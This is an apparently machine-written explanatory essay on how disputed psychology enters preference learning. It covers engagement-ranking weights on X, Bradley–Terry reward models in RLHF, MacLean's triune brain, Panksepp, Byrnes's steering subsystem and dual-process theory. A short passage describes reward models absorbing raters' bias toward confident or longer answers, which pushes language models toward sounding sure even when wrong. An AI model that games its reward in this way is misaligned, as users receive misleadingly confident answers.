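# How contested psychology shapes the design of preference-learning systems

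## How systems learn preferences, and where psychology enters

A preference-learning system is software that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour, and then acts on the inference. Two widely used kinds are recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees, and AI language models that developers have tuned with human feedback. Neither kind has direct access to what people want. A recommender has a log of taps and pauses, while the developers of a language model have many judgements about which of two answers was better. To infer what people want from these records, a designer has to assume something about how people choose and what mistakes they make, and designers have often taken those assumptions from psychology.

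Some of the psychology that preference-learning systems draw on is disputed or discredited. Neuroscientists reject the triune brain, the theory that the human brain has reptilian, old mammalian and new mammalian layers. Psychologists still argue over dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Several well-known effects in everyday behaviour were smaller or absent when other researchers repeated the experiments. How much this matters for a given system depends on how that system uses the borrowed idea.

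### Ranking by predicted engagement

Many large feeds rank items by engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, replies or watch time. X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually well-documented case because the company has published much of its code, though outsiders cannot check that the published code is the code that runs. As X (2026) describes its "For You" feed, the software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from a search across the whole platform. It drops duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then takes the person's recent history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this person will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, linger over it, follow its author, and so on. The list also has four unwelcome outcomes: marking the post "not interested", muting or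 blocking the author, and reporting. Last comes a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The unwelcome actions carry negative weights. After a few adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the feed shows the posts in order of score.

Changing the weights can change which post ranks first, even when the reader's habits stay the same. In the 2023 version of the code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply to 5. Suppose the network gives post A a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives post B a 6% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. Counting just these two actions, A scores 0.235 and B scores 0.30 on the 2023 weights, so B ranks first. On the August 2026 weights,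 A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.13, so A ranks first. Now add a one-in-a-thousand chance that the reader marks A "not interested". Mick, in a user's commentary on the code called *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, puts the weight of that action at −43.2 in August, which would lower A's score by 0.043 and put it below B again. Mick puts the same weight at −55.72 by about the end of November, with the like up to 0.708.

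The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, not the number of likes a post has collected. They therefore don't mean that a reply is "worth" ten likes. The weights also compensate for frequency, since a rare action needs a large multiplier to affect the ranking.

Still, somebody chose them, and the step from "this person will probably reply" to "this person should see it" needs a justification. The usual one is revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Economists apply it to shoppers: someone who takes apples when pears cost the same is taken to prefer apples. Applied to a feed, it means that a reply is evidence that the reader was glad to see the post, which is doubtful if the reader replied in anger. An engagement ranker can work without this assumption because its calculations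 require only accurate predictions of behaviour, and a company could say that it wants replies because they are good for business. The company relies on the assumption when it says that the feed gives people what they want.

### Training a language model on comparisons

Developers of language models more often ask people directly which answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one. Developers record the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, and use these records to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the reward model "a learned judge". Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers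 more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, as in the outline of RLHF in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026).

The raters never supply a number, only a pick. What connects the picks to the rewards is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

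Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Because the probabilities depend only on the gap, adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change them. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

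Fitting a reward model means running this calculation backwards. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the score gap that best fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. A pair may get just one judgement, though, so the network has to generalise from many different pairs. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's actual choice. If the network scored the chosen answer 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31; if it scored it 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss until its predicted win rates match the human ones as closely as possible. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, adjusts the language model directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model, but uses the same formula.

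### Mistakes as noise

An error model is an assumption about how people's choices depart from their preferences. Bradley–Terry includes one. A standard way to derive its formula is to assume that each answer has a fixed reward, that the rater perceives each reward with a random error, and that the rater picks the answer whose reward looks higher at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly. Economists have long used the same equation, with a hidden "utility" in place of the reward, and call it the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. On this account, the 27% who chose the answer with the lower reward made random mistakes. Such mistakes have no common cause and become rarer as the gap between the rewards widens.

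Real raters' errors often have shared causes. Raters work under time pressure and from instructions, and they may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, a weakness that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one sounds surer and 73% of raters pick it. The true gap in quality is 0, but the fitted gap is 1. Bradley–Terry has no separate term for a bias that raters share, so the bias becomes part of the reward, and the next stage of training pushes the language model towards sounding sure. Longer answers also tend to score higher, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a limitation of the formula that developers have to correct for explicitly. It also lists ties, which the basic formula cannot represent, and circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

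Disagreement between raters raises a different problem. Suppose that 73 out of 100 people would always prefer A and the other 27 would always prefer B. Nobody has made a mistake, yet the fitted gap is again 1, as if everyone shared one preference and sometimes misjudged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that pooling many people's judgements in this way "does not recover a neutral 'human preference'". The single score depends on who the raters were and how the developers sampled them.

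A good reply to these objections is that nobody has to believe the Bradley–Terry formula to use it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the formula because it gives a simple loss, and says that it "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic". That seems a sound defence of using Bradley–Terry as a fitting tool, but it does not justify treating the fitted reward as a measure of what people want. That interpretation requires the errors to really be noise. Collecting more of the same comparisons would not show whether they are, because behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors.

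### Label, form and premise

A psychological idea can enter a design as a label, a mathematical form or a factual premise. The two uses of Bradley–Terry are examples of this.

A music service might run a quick filter over a million songs and then a slow, careful ranker over the few hundred that remain. Its engineers might name the stages System 1 and System 2, after the two kinds of thinking in dual-process theory. The psychology here is only a label. The engineers split the job because the ranker is too slow for a million songs, and they would have done so without the theory.

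In another imaginary example, an online grocer wants old purchases to count for less than recent ones when it suggests a shopping list. It borrows a mathematical form from psychology, the curve that psychologists fitted to how people forget word lists, and keeps it because it predicts next week's orders better than a straight line did.

A design can rest on a psychological premise. For example, a news app might make readers wait ten seconds before they share an article because its designers believe a pause lets a deliberate part of the mind overrule an impulsive part. If minds do not work that way, the designers have no reason left to expect the wait to do more than delay sharing.

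One way to find out which role an idea plays is to remove the psychological claim and check whether the design conclusion still follows. The music service passes this test. The grocer passes as long as the curve keeps predicting orders, even if the science of memory changes. The news app fails, so its design depends on the claim, whether or not the claim is true. Failing the test does not make the app a bad one. If its designers ran a trial and found that readers who had to wait shared fewer articles they later regretted sharing, the trial would justify the delay, and the designers could drop the theory.

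An idea's role can also change while the code stays the same. A manager at the grocer might conclude from the curve that customers have forgotten whatever they bought over three months ago, so the shop can advertise those products to them as new. The manager is now using the curve as a premise about memory, which is poorly supported because the curve came from word lists and the shop tested it only on orders. The role of Bradley–Terry changes in the same way when someone goes from "this reward predicts what raters pick" to "this reward is what raters value". Borrowed forms are common in AI training. For example, KTO, a method for tuning language models, takes the shape of its objective from a theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

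### How well psychological findings hold up

For a premise, the state of the evidence matters, and a few terms come up whenever researchers discuss it.

An effect size measures how large a difference or relationship is. One common measure is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Its square gives the proportion of variation that two quantities share. Another measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Effect size is separate from statistical significance. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect, and with enough participants even a tiny effect will be significant.

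Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. It hides failures and inflates average effects. In a study of 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10 and journals accept only significant results, every positive correlation published from such studies will be nearly three times the true value or more. Selection for significant results is strong. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 89.6% of the outcomes reported in a sample of 200 papers from these fields were significant.

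Preregistration is one remedy. Researchers file their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before they collect data, so readers can tell whether the researchers tried ten analyses and reported only the one that supported their hypothesis.

A replication tests the same question on new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes replication from reproducibility, which means getting the same result from the same data and analysis, and from robustness, which means getting a similar result from the same data with a different but reasonable analysis. Even reproducing a result can be hard. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project on 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully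 reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the authors' final datasets, and 28% when they started from the raw data.

Large-scale replication in psychology became famous in 2015, when the Open Science Collaboration, a group of some 270 researchers, reported its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. About 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals, and their effects were on average about half as large.

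The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, whose main results came out in April 2026. For its replication arm, Tyner and colleagues tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, published from 2009 to 2018, on new or previously unused data. The replications were generally much larger than the originals, and the median study had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. By the usual criterion of a significant result in the same direction, 49% of the papers replicated. About 40% gave a null result, and nearly 10% gave a significant result with a different pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which means that the variables typically shared about 1% of their variation rather than 6%. Psychology was close to the average, with 49% of its 58 papers replicating and the median correlation falling from 0.29 to 0.11.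 Psychology drew most of the attention after 2015, but Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, stressed that the rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science were similar.

"About half" is a rough figure. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen ways of judging success and got rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the SCORE data and concluded that one original study and one replication often carry too little information to decide whether the finding replicated. When he combined each pair and corrected for likely bias in the original, the estimates were much closer to the replication result than to the original, but he could still reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method. So quite a few of the findings that failed to replicate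 may be real but small. Newer work may also replicate more often than these older papers, because more of it is preregistered and has open data. An overall rate is also a poor guide to any particular finding, and informed people can predict outcomes better than the base rate does. In SCORE's two forecasting projects, predictions of replication outcomes were 76% and 78% accurate, according to the Center for Open Science.

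A failed replication, a shrunken effect and a refuted theory call for different responses, though people often conflate them. A single failed replication may be a false negative, or the new setting may differ from the old in some way that matters. A shrunken effect is still in the expected direction, but may be too small to be worth acting on. A theory explains effects, and it can be wrong even when every experiment behind it replicates. Tyner and colleagues themselves note that two studies can share a confound or a faulty measure, leading researchers to misinterpret the same result in both.

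If one attempt to replicate the study that inspired the news app's ten-second wait failed, the designers would have a reason to run a trial. If the effect turned out to be smaller than first reported, they would need to ask whether the wait is worth keeping, since one that prevents one regretted share in a hundred may annoy more people than it helps. If the theory of the two parts of the mind were rejected, the wait might still reduce shares for another reason, such as boredom. But the designers could no longer infer that a pause will work equally well on purchases or comments, or that whatever readers still share after ten seconds is what they really want to share.

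## The triune brain and the idea of primitive drives

People often blame lapses of self-control on an older, more animal part of the brain. The best-known scientific version of that idea is the triune brain, a theory that the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed over four decades from 1949. Pogliano reports in *Lucky Triune Brain. Chronicles of Paul D. MacLean’s Neuro-Catchword* that John Durant, a professor of public understanding of science, judged it in 1990 to be probably the most influential idea in postwar brain science, at least among the public. The theory matters for preference learning because it seems to offer a way to sort choices. If some clicks come from a primitive layer and others from a rational one, a designer has a reason to trust the rational clicks and discount the rest.

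### MacLean's three layers

In 1949 MacLean argued that an old "visceral brain" governs feeling while the newest cortex handles intellect, and in 1952 he gave the old part its current name, the limbic system. He later added a third, even older part. *The Brain's Generation Gap*, based on lectures from 1971 and 1972, sets out the complete scheme.

| Layer | Main structures | Supposed origin | Supposed role |
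|---|---|---|---|
| Reptilian | Basal ganglia, large clusters of nerve cells deep in the forebrain | Reptiles, about 250 million years ago | Territory, mating displays, social rank, ritual |
| Old mammalian | Limbic system, a ring of cortex around the brainstem and the structures connected to it | Early mammals | Emotions that serve survival and reproduction |
| New mammalian | Neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain | Later mammals, culminating in humans | Language, arithmetic, abstract thought |

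MacLean was more careful than many of his followers about how independent the layers are. He insisted that they are not "separate, autonomous entities" and stressed their many connections. But he also called them three "biocomputers", each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time, and thought that they could work "somewhat independently". The McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* sums up the popular version as a crocodile, a mouse and a human fighting for control of one body. That version exaggerates the partial independence that MacLean did believe in.

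MacLean supported his theory with experiments on squirrel monkeys. Some males respond to their own reflection with the genital display that they also use in threats and courtship. MacLean picked monkeys that did this almost every time, removed part of the brain, and tested them again. Many that lost large parts of the limbic system or the neocortex kept displaying. Monkeys with damage to the pallidum, one part of the basal ganglia, sometimes stopped for weeks or months, although they could still defend themselves and even overpower the dominant animal. His evidence about the limbic system came partly from epilepsy. Seizures in or near the limbic cortex can cause fear, anger or a groundless conviction of having found the absolute truth, and they tend not to spread to the neocortex. MacLean suspected that this separation contributes to conflicts between what people think and what they feel.

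Those results show that the pallidum matters for one display in monkeys, and that limbic seizures can produce feelings. The theory is much broader. It combines three claims: that the human forebrain contains three distinct formations, that they evolved one after another, and that instinct, emotion and reason each belong to one of them.

### The same parts in other animals

The evolutionary claim has held up worst. No living reptile is an ancestor of mammals, as MacLean himself acknowledged, so anatomists cannot tell which brain structures evolved first just by examining a lizard. Instead, they usually look for a structure with the same position, wiring and active genes in two distant branches of the family tree, and infer that their common ancestor had it too. They call such structures homologous.

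Lampreys, which are jawless fish, make a good test because their line split early from that of other vertebrates. *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* puts the split at about 500 million years ago, and *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* at about 560 million. Lampreys have basal ganglia whose basic circuit is virtually identical to that of mammals. The "reptilian" layer is therefore at least twice as old as the reptiles MacLean traced it to.

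Gerald Cory, who edited a book in MacLean's support, suggested renaming the bottom layer the "early vertebrate complex" in 2002, as a reader points out in a comment on Myers's *Psychologists don’t really believe that, do they?* (2020). The new name would rescue the sequence only if the upper layers came later, but their forerunners are also very old. The hippocampus, a limbic structure important for memory, has counterparts in birds, reptiles, amphibians and cartilaginous fish such as sharks, according to *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus*. *The proto-cortical amygdala* describes reptilian counterparts of the amygdala, a limbic structure that many people associate with fear. *A lamprey neural cell type atlas* found that even lampreys have cells with genetic markers of part of the mouse amygdala.

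The top layer, the mammalian neocortex, has old roots too. It develops from the pallium, the roof of the forebrain. Lampreys have a small pallium with areas for movement, vision and bodily sensation. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* concludes that the basic design of the vertebrate nervous system, including the pallium, already existed when the lamprey line split off. The numbers of neurons and small circuits then grew enormously in the line leading to primates, but the overall plan stayed the same.

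Some of the matches are uncertain. Anatomists had classed one region of the lamprey brain as medial pallium, the part that becomes the hippocampus in mammals, but the lamprey atlas reassigned it to a different division of the brain. The pallium folds outwards in the embryos of bony fish and inwards in those of mammals, and *Epigenetically distinct synaptic architecture in clonal compartments in the teleostean dorsal pallium* describes an intense debate over which parts correspond. Only mammals have a six-layered neocortex. MacLean also allowed that reptiles have a rudimentary cortex, so he was not as wrong as his popularisers. But the remaining disputes are about which old part became which new one, and none supports the idea that mammals gained an emotional brain that earlier animals lacked.

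Some changes in brain evolution did happen in sequence. *Five Breakthroughs*, for example, proposes an order in which changes to the brain made new behaviours possible, from the first animals with left and right sides to humans. Such an order is compatible with a branching tree, but a ladder from fish through lizard and rat to human is not, because it treats living relatives as stages in human evolution. Lizards have had exactly as long to change since their common ancestor with humans as humans have.

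Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) wrote in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* that neurobiologists had long discredited the layered account, yet many psychologists still believed it. They sampled 20 introductory psychology textbooks published between 2009 and 2017. Fourteen discussed brain evolution, and 12 of those (86%) contained at least one error of this type. The most widely used textbook, in a passage that Myers reproduces from the article, moves from sharks to rodents to humans and compares the brain to a landscape in which new ground covers old. The survey is small, and a single bad sentence is enough for a textbook to count as inaccurate, but it helps explain why educated people, including software designers, may have learned the theory as fact.

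The functional claim also has problems. The basal ganglia, together with the chemical messenger dopamine, are central to learning which movements bring rewards. This fits poorly with the idea that they store fixed instincts, although MacLean did allow that the reptilian brain also holds learned routines. The limbic system doesn't correspond neatly to emotion either. As Pogliano recounts, the neurologists Antonio Damasio and G. W. Van Hoesen pointed out in 1983 that parts of it are important for memory and attention, and that areas outside it are decisive for emotion. *Refocusing neuroscience* lists connections between the amygdala and all four major sectors of the pallium. Such dense wiring makes a clean division between emotional and thinking parts of the brain hard to defend, although it does not rule out specialisation.

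The anatomical claim holds in a weak form. The basal ganglia, the limbic cortex and the neocortex differ in chemistry and in how their cells are arranged, but anatomists reject the conclusion that they are three brains.

### Keeping it as a metaphor

Few specialists defend the theory now, but several people have defended it as a useful picture. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist who knew MacLean and thinks his view of evolution was wrong, told Pogliano that theories "don't have to be right to be useful" if they lead to useful research, and that MacLean's did. Some psychiatrists have used the model to ask whether a symptom was once adaptive. *Neural and Mental Hierarchies* gives the example of depressed mood, which resembles the submissive behaviour that keeps the peace in groups of animals. In everyday use, "inner lizard" is also a short way of saying that people have strong urges with a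 long history, which can override a sensible plan.

The triune picture also falsely implies that reason is newer, separate and better, which is the psychoanalyst Arnold Modell's old complaint about MacLean. If a user writes a long message to a grieving friend at midnight and compares insurance policies the next morning, a designer who accepts the picture might treat the message as an emotional lapse and the insurance as the user's real preference. Nothing in the anatomy supports that. Deacon's defence also fits a laboratory better than a product team, because a wrong theory in a laboratory leads to experiments that can expose it, whereas a wrong theory in a product can stay in the ranking formula for years. The triune model isn't needed to say that people do things they later regret.

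### Apps and the "lizard brain"

The complaint that technology plays on primitive parts of the brain is as old as the theory. In his lectures, MacLean worried that television brought "crowding, violence, and imitation right into the living room". He thought the neocortex might keep up with the pace of modern life, but the two "animal brains" would go on at the speed of a horse and buggy. The astronomer Carl Sagan then popularized the theory in his book *The Dragons of Eden*.

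Critics of social media often talk about a "lizard brain" or "Paleolithic emotions". The biologist E. O. Wilson made the second phrase famous when he said that humanity combines such emotions with medieval institutions and godlike technology, and Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, has often repeated the line. The two phrases mean different things. "Paleolithic emotions" describes a mismatch between the environment in which human drives took shape and the one in which they now operate. It cannot refer to a reptilian layer of the brain, because people in the Old Stone Age already had a large neocortex.

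The mismatch claim does not depend on MacLean's model. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, reject his evolutionary layers but still argue that processed sugar, addictive drugs and social media hijack innate drives. They compare people with caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier, but the caribou migrate at the same time and miss the food. The comparison illustrates well how a drive can misfire, but it is not evidence that social media feeds exploit one. Showing that a feed exploits a craving for approval would require measuring whether people return to it for approval and whether doing so leaves them worse off.

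The removal test from the previous section gives different results for three conclusions a critic might draw. The first is that a feed gets people to do things they later regret. Without the triune brain, this conclusion still depends on evidence about regret, so "lizard brain" was only a label. The second is that a company should ignore quick, emotional clicks because they come from a part of the brain that isn't really the user. This argument uses the layers as a premise and fails without them. The third is that users cannot learn to resist an app because their reptilian brain never learns. This argument fails too, and the basal ganglia, which the triune model assigns to the reptilian layer, are heavily involved in learning.

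Other theories, such as that of System 1 and System 2, also divide the mind into an impulsive part and a controlled part. Some brain-imaging researchers have attributed impatience to the limbic system having the stronger influence on a choice. Those claims have their own evidence, so the rejection of MacLean's evolutionary account does not settle whether they are true.

### Mammalian emotions as a starting point for AI

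A more serious proposal came from AI safety. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) asked what an AI system should assume about people before it has observed any. They had in mind inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behavior. Such a system needs a starting guess, or prior, and Sarma and Hay suggested basing it on the emotions that humans share with other mammals. They informally described human values as consisting of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution.

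For the mammalian part, they used the work of Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals. Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven listed seven systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each has a typical pattern of behaviour and a location in the brain, which is known with varying precision. Fear, for instance, involves parts of the amygdala, the hypothalamus and a region of the midbrain. The location of play is the least certain.

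The prior is meant to prevent mistakes like the one in their example, where a household robot looking for a nutritious dinner might cook the family pet because it missed that the family loves it. Suppose two robots each consider two explanations for a rabbit in the house, companion or food. They see the owner feed the rabbit, which is equally likely either way, so their beliefs don't change. The robot that began 95% sure of "companion", because mammals bond and care, leaves the rabbit alone, while the one that began with even odds remains undecided. Now suppose both robots are on a farm that raises rabbits for meat, where each new observation is four times as likely if the rabbit is food. The robot that began with even odds gives "companion" a 20% probability after one observation, while the other needs three to get down to about 23%. A good prior therefore prevents mistakes when behaviour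 is ambiguous, but a bad one takes extra observations to correct, and it never gets corrected if no behaviour distinguishes the two explanations.

Sarma and Hay never mention MacLean or his triune brain theory, but their proposal has an indirect link to it through Panksepp, who wrote in 1998 of "three evolutionary strata of the mammalian brain". The web page *Triune Brain Theory* (2015) quotes that passage beside MacLean's diagram. Sarma and Hay divide the brain more simply, matching the regions below the neocortex roughly with emotion and the neocortex with cognition.

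Most of the proposal holds without MacLean's sequence of layers, because mammals could share emotional circuits whether those circuits first appeared in mammals or in fish. But its idea of an AI that combines "mammalian values" with artificial cognition is at risk, because it requires values and cognition to be separable enough for an engineer to keep one and replace the other. Brain regions match mental functions too loosely to guarantee that.

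Panksepp's claims matter much more to the proposal, and psychologists and neuroscientists dispute them. He held that emotions are inherited programs in circuits that all mammals have. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues instead that the brain constructs emotions from bodily feelings, past experience and concepts that people learn from those around them. She also criticizes MacLean. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Acting rash or unwise?* (2021), an excerpt from a review of one of her books, she calls the inner lizard a myth and says that all mammals, and most likely all vertebrates, build their brains on a single plan. Panksepp could accept the single plan, since his theory depends on circuits that species share. He and Barrett disagree about what those circuits do.

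Chen and Macosko collect research that supports part of Panksepp's case. Scientists have set off thirst, itch, nausea and something like the experience of social isolation in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells. Stimulation deep in the brain has brought on despair or shame in a few human patients. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that nothing specific is innate. But they do not show that there are seven systems, or that "care" in a rat is the same as what a person values in a friendship. Barrett can accept that a circuit for freezing or fleeing is innate and still deny that the circuit is the emotion of fear.

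This difference affects what Sarma and Hay can build into their prior. If Panksepp is right, an engineer can write down seven kinds of motive and expect to find them in every culture. If Barrett is right, culture helps shape the emotions themselves, so the mammalian part can't be separated from the cultural part, and an engineer can safely assume only things like hunger, pain, warmth and company. A value-learning system could still start from those. It could also take its prior from another source, as today's language models do by starting with an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about pets and why people keep them.

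### Checking the foundations

Sarma and Hay saw the weakness and, with the neuroscientist Adam Safron, proposed an organised effort to check the research on which such a design would rest. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), they called for replications of "linchpin results", findings whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of work. Anyone could nominate a study on an open, wiki-style list. Experts would then debate the nominations, perhaps using the Delphi method, in which a panel gives its opinions over several rounds until it approaches agreement. The paper's first suggested candidates were the findings behind rival theories of emotion. It cited Barrett's view that the older literature contains questionable conclusions based on studies of limited scope and uncertain reliability.

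Replication can resolve only some of those doubts. If a second laboratory stimulates the same cells and the animals freeze again, Panksepp's followers will still interpret the freezing as fear, and Barrett will still disagree. The proposal allowed for such disputes. In addition to linchpin results, it called for a list of linchpin controversies that experts would work through in workshops and special journal issues.

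In a 2018 follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay reported that they had opened a project on the Open Science Framework, a public site for sharing research, and were collecting suggestions for studies to replicate. They also loosened their original scheme. They suggested that the emotional foundation might extend beyond mammals to other vertebrates and animals, and added a middle category for drives that humans have elaborated in their own way, such as storytelling, gift giving and loyalty to a group. They noted that the basal ganglia are common to vertebrates, including zebrafish. These changes moved the scheme further from a stack of layers with a mammalian one in the middle.

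### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a newer account of the brain that at first sounds like MacLean's, but with two parts instead of three. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. Byrnes thinks it starts life with almost no knowledge, like an untrained neural network. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies its circuits in detail. Among other things, the steering subsystem sends the rewards from which the rest of the brain learns. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the account "a remarkable synthesis".

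Byrnes admits that his model resembles the triune brain, which he considers plainly wrong, but says that he sorts brain parts by whether they learn from scratch, whereas MacLean sorted them by age. He holds that both kinds are ancient, and even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body. His boundary also divides MacLean's groups. The amygdala and hippocampus, which MacLean put with the emotional brain, are among the parts that learn. In the version that Chen and Macosko adopt, the basal ganglia are split too, with the striatum among the parts that learn and the pallidum on the steering side. That split fits MacLean's squirrel monkeys rather well, since damage to the pallidum stopped their inborn display.

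Chen and Macosko offer evidence from maps of the cells in the mouse brain. The learning regions, the cortex and cerebellum, repeat a modest set of cell types, while the steering regions, the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain great numbers of distinct types. Biologists had expected the cortex to have the greatest variety because it has so many neurons. Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law, in which the number of cell types grows as the number of neurons raised to some exponent. The exponent is below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. For illustration, a hundred times more neurons would bring only ten times more types with an exponent of 0.5, but about 250 times more with an exponent of 1.2. One would expect this difference if the learning regions scale up a general learning method and the steering regions add a special-purpose circuit for each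 new job.

Byrnes's account does differ from MacLean's on evolution, since it makes none of the claims that evidence from lampreys refutes. Its claims about function are less secure. A pattern of cell types in mice is consistent with his division, but it does not show that the cortex learns from scratch or that every motive begins in the hypothalamus and brainstem. This support is also not independent, because Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing.

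This gives AI researchers little they did not already have. A reinforcement-learning system has a reward function and a learner regardless of how brains work. Chen and Macosko's example is the chess program AlphaZero, which gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and learns everything else. Their bolder suggestion, which does depend on the neuroscience, is that AI may be hard to align with human aims because it lacks the rich set of competing drives that evolution gave animals. If brains have no such steering system, that explanation loses its support. Even if they do, it is doubtful that giving AI similar drives would solve the problem, because the same article describes how sugar and social media defeat those drives in people.

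Byrnes, Chen and Macosko place compassion and curiosity among the innate drives, along with hunger and lust. If they are right, the wish to comfort a friend and the wish for another biscuit both start in the steering subsystem, and both lead to action through what a person has learned. In that case, a designer who infers preferences from behaviour cannot use the wishes' origin in the brain to determine which one the person would stand by.

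## Dual-process theory and its critics

The distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking goes back to antiquity, but modern dual-process theories of reasoning grew out of research in the 1970s and 1980s. Keith Stanovich named the two kinds System 1 and System 2 in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the names famous. Unlike the triune brain, dual-process theory still has many defenders among researchers who study reasoning. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, lists applications that range from medical diagnosis to belief in fake news.

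In a standard example, people choose one of two trays of marbles and win a prize if they draw a red one. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. People often pick the large tray because nine is more than one, although it gives a 9% chance of winning and the small tray gives 10%. In Kahneman's account, System 1 immediately suggests the large tray. System 2 could check the suggestion and overrule it, but checking takes effort and most people skip it. Some other theorists think both kinds of thinking start together and compete.

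In several versions of the theory, System 1 is also an evolutionarily old mind, similar to that of other animals, and System 2 is a new and distinctively human one. This idea closely resembles MacLean's triune brain, but the rest of the theory does not depend on it. The psychologist Jonathan Evans, who had once proposed such a version, pointed out in 2006 that intuitive processing does not always come from brain areas that researchers regard as old.

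A designer who talks about System 1 and System 2 might be relying on any of five claims, each stronger than the one above it:

1. Some thinking is faster and takes less effort than other thinking.
2. The features of each kind go together, so that fast thinking is also effortless, unconscious and hard to control.
3. People can reach some answers only by deliberating.
4. The mind contains two distinct systems.
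5. The slow system speaks for the person's real interests.

### Fast and slow decisions

Nobody seriously disputes that some thinking is faster and easier. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) gave 128 people 60 choices each between two imaginary stocks. For every choice, four experts predicted whether each stock would do well, and the screen showed how often each expert had been right. The researchers told 67 participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to reflect and take their time. The intuitive group averaged 5.6 seconds per choice and the deliberating group 9.2. The deliberating group also described their decisions as more conscious.

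Speed is a poor sign of impulsiveness, though, because easy decisions are fast too. Across the 60 choices, those that participants felt surer about tended to be faster, with a correlation of −0.71 between confidence and decision time. Suppose a video app ignores every tap made within two seconds because its designers assume such taps are impulsive. If 600 of 1,000 taps are that fast, and 450 of those come from people who recognised a series they follow, the app discards 450 good signals to remove 150 doubtful ones.

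### Whether the features go together

The app's rule would make more sense if fast choices were usually also unintended or uncontrolled. In 2018 the Yale psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh disputed the assumption that such features come in two sets. They considered whether a mental process is intentional, controllable, conscious, and efficient, meaning that it uses little mental capacity. They argued that nobody had shown these four features to be correlated in the way the theory requires.

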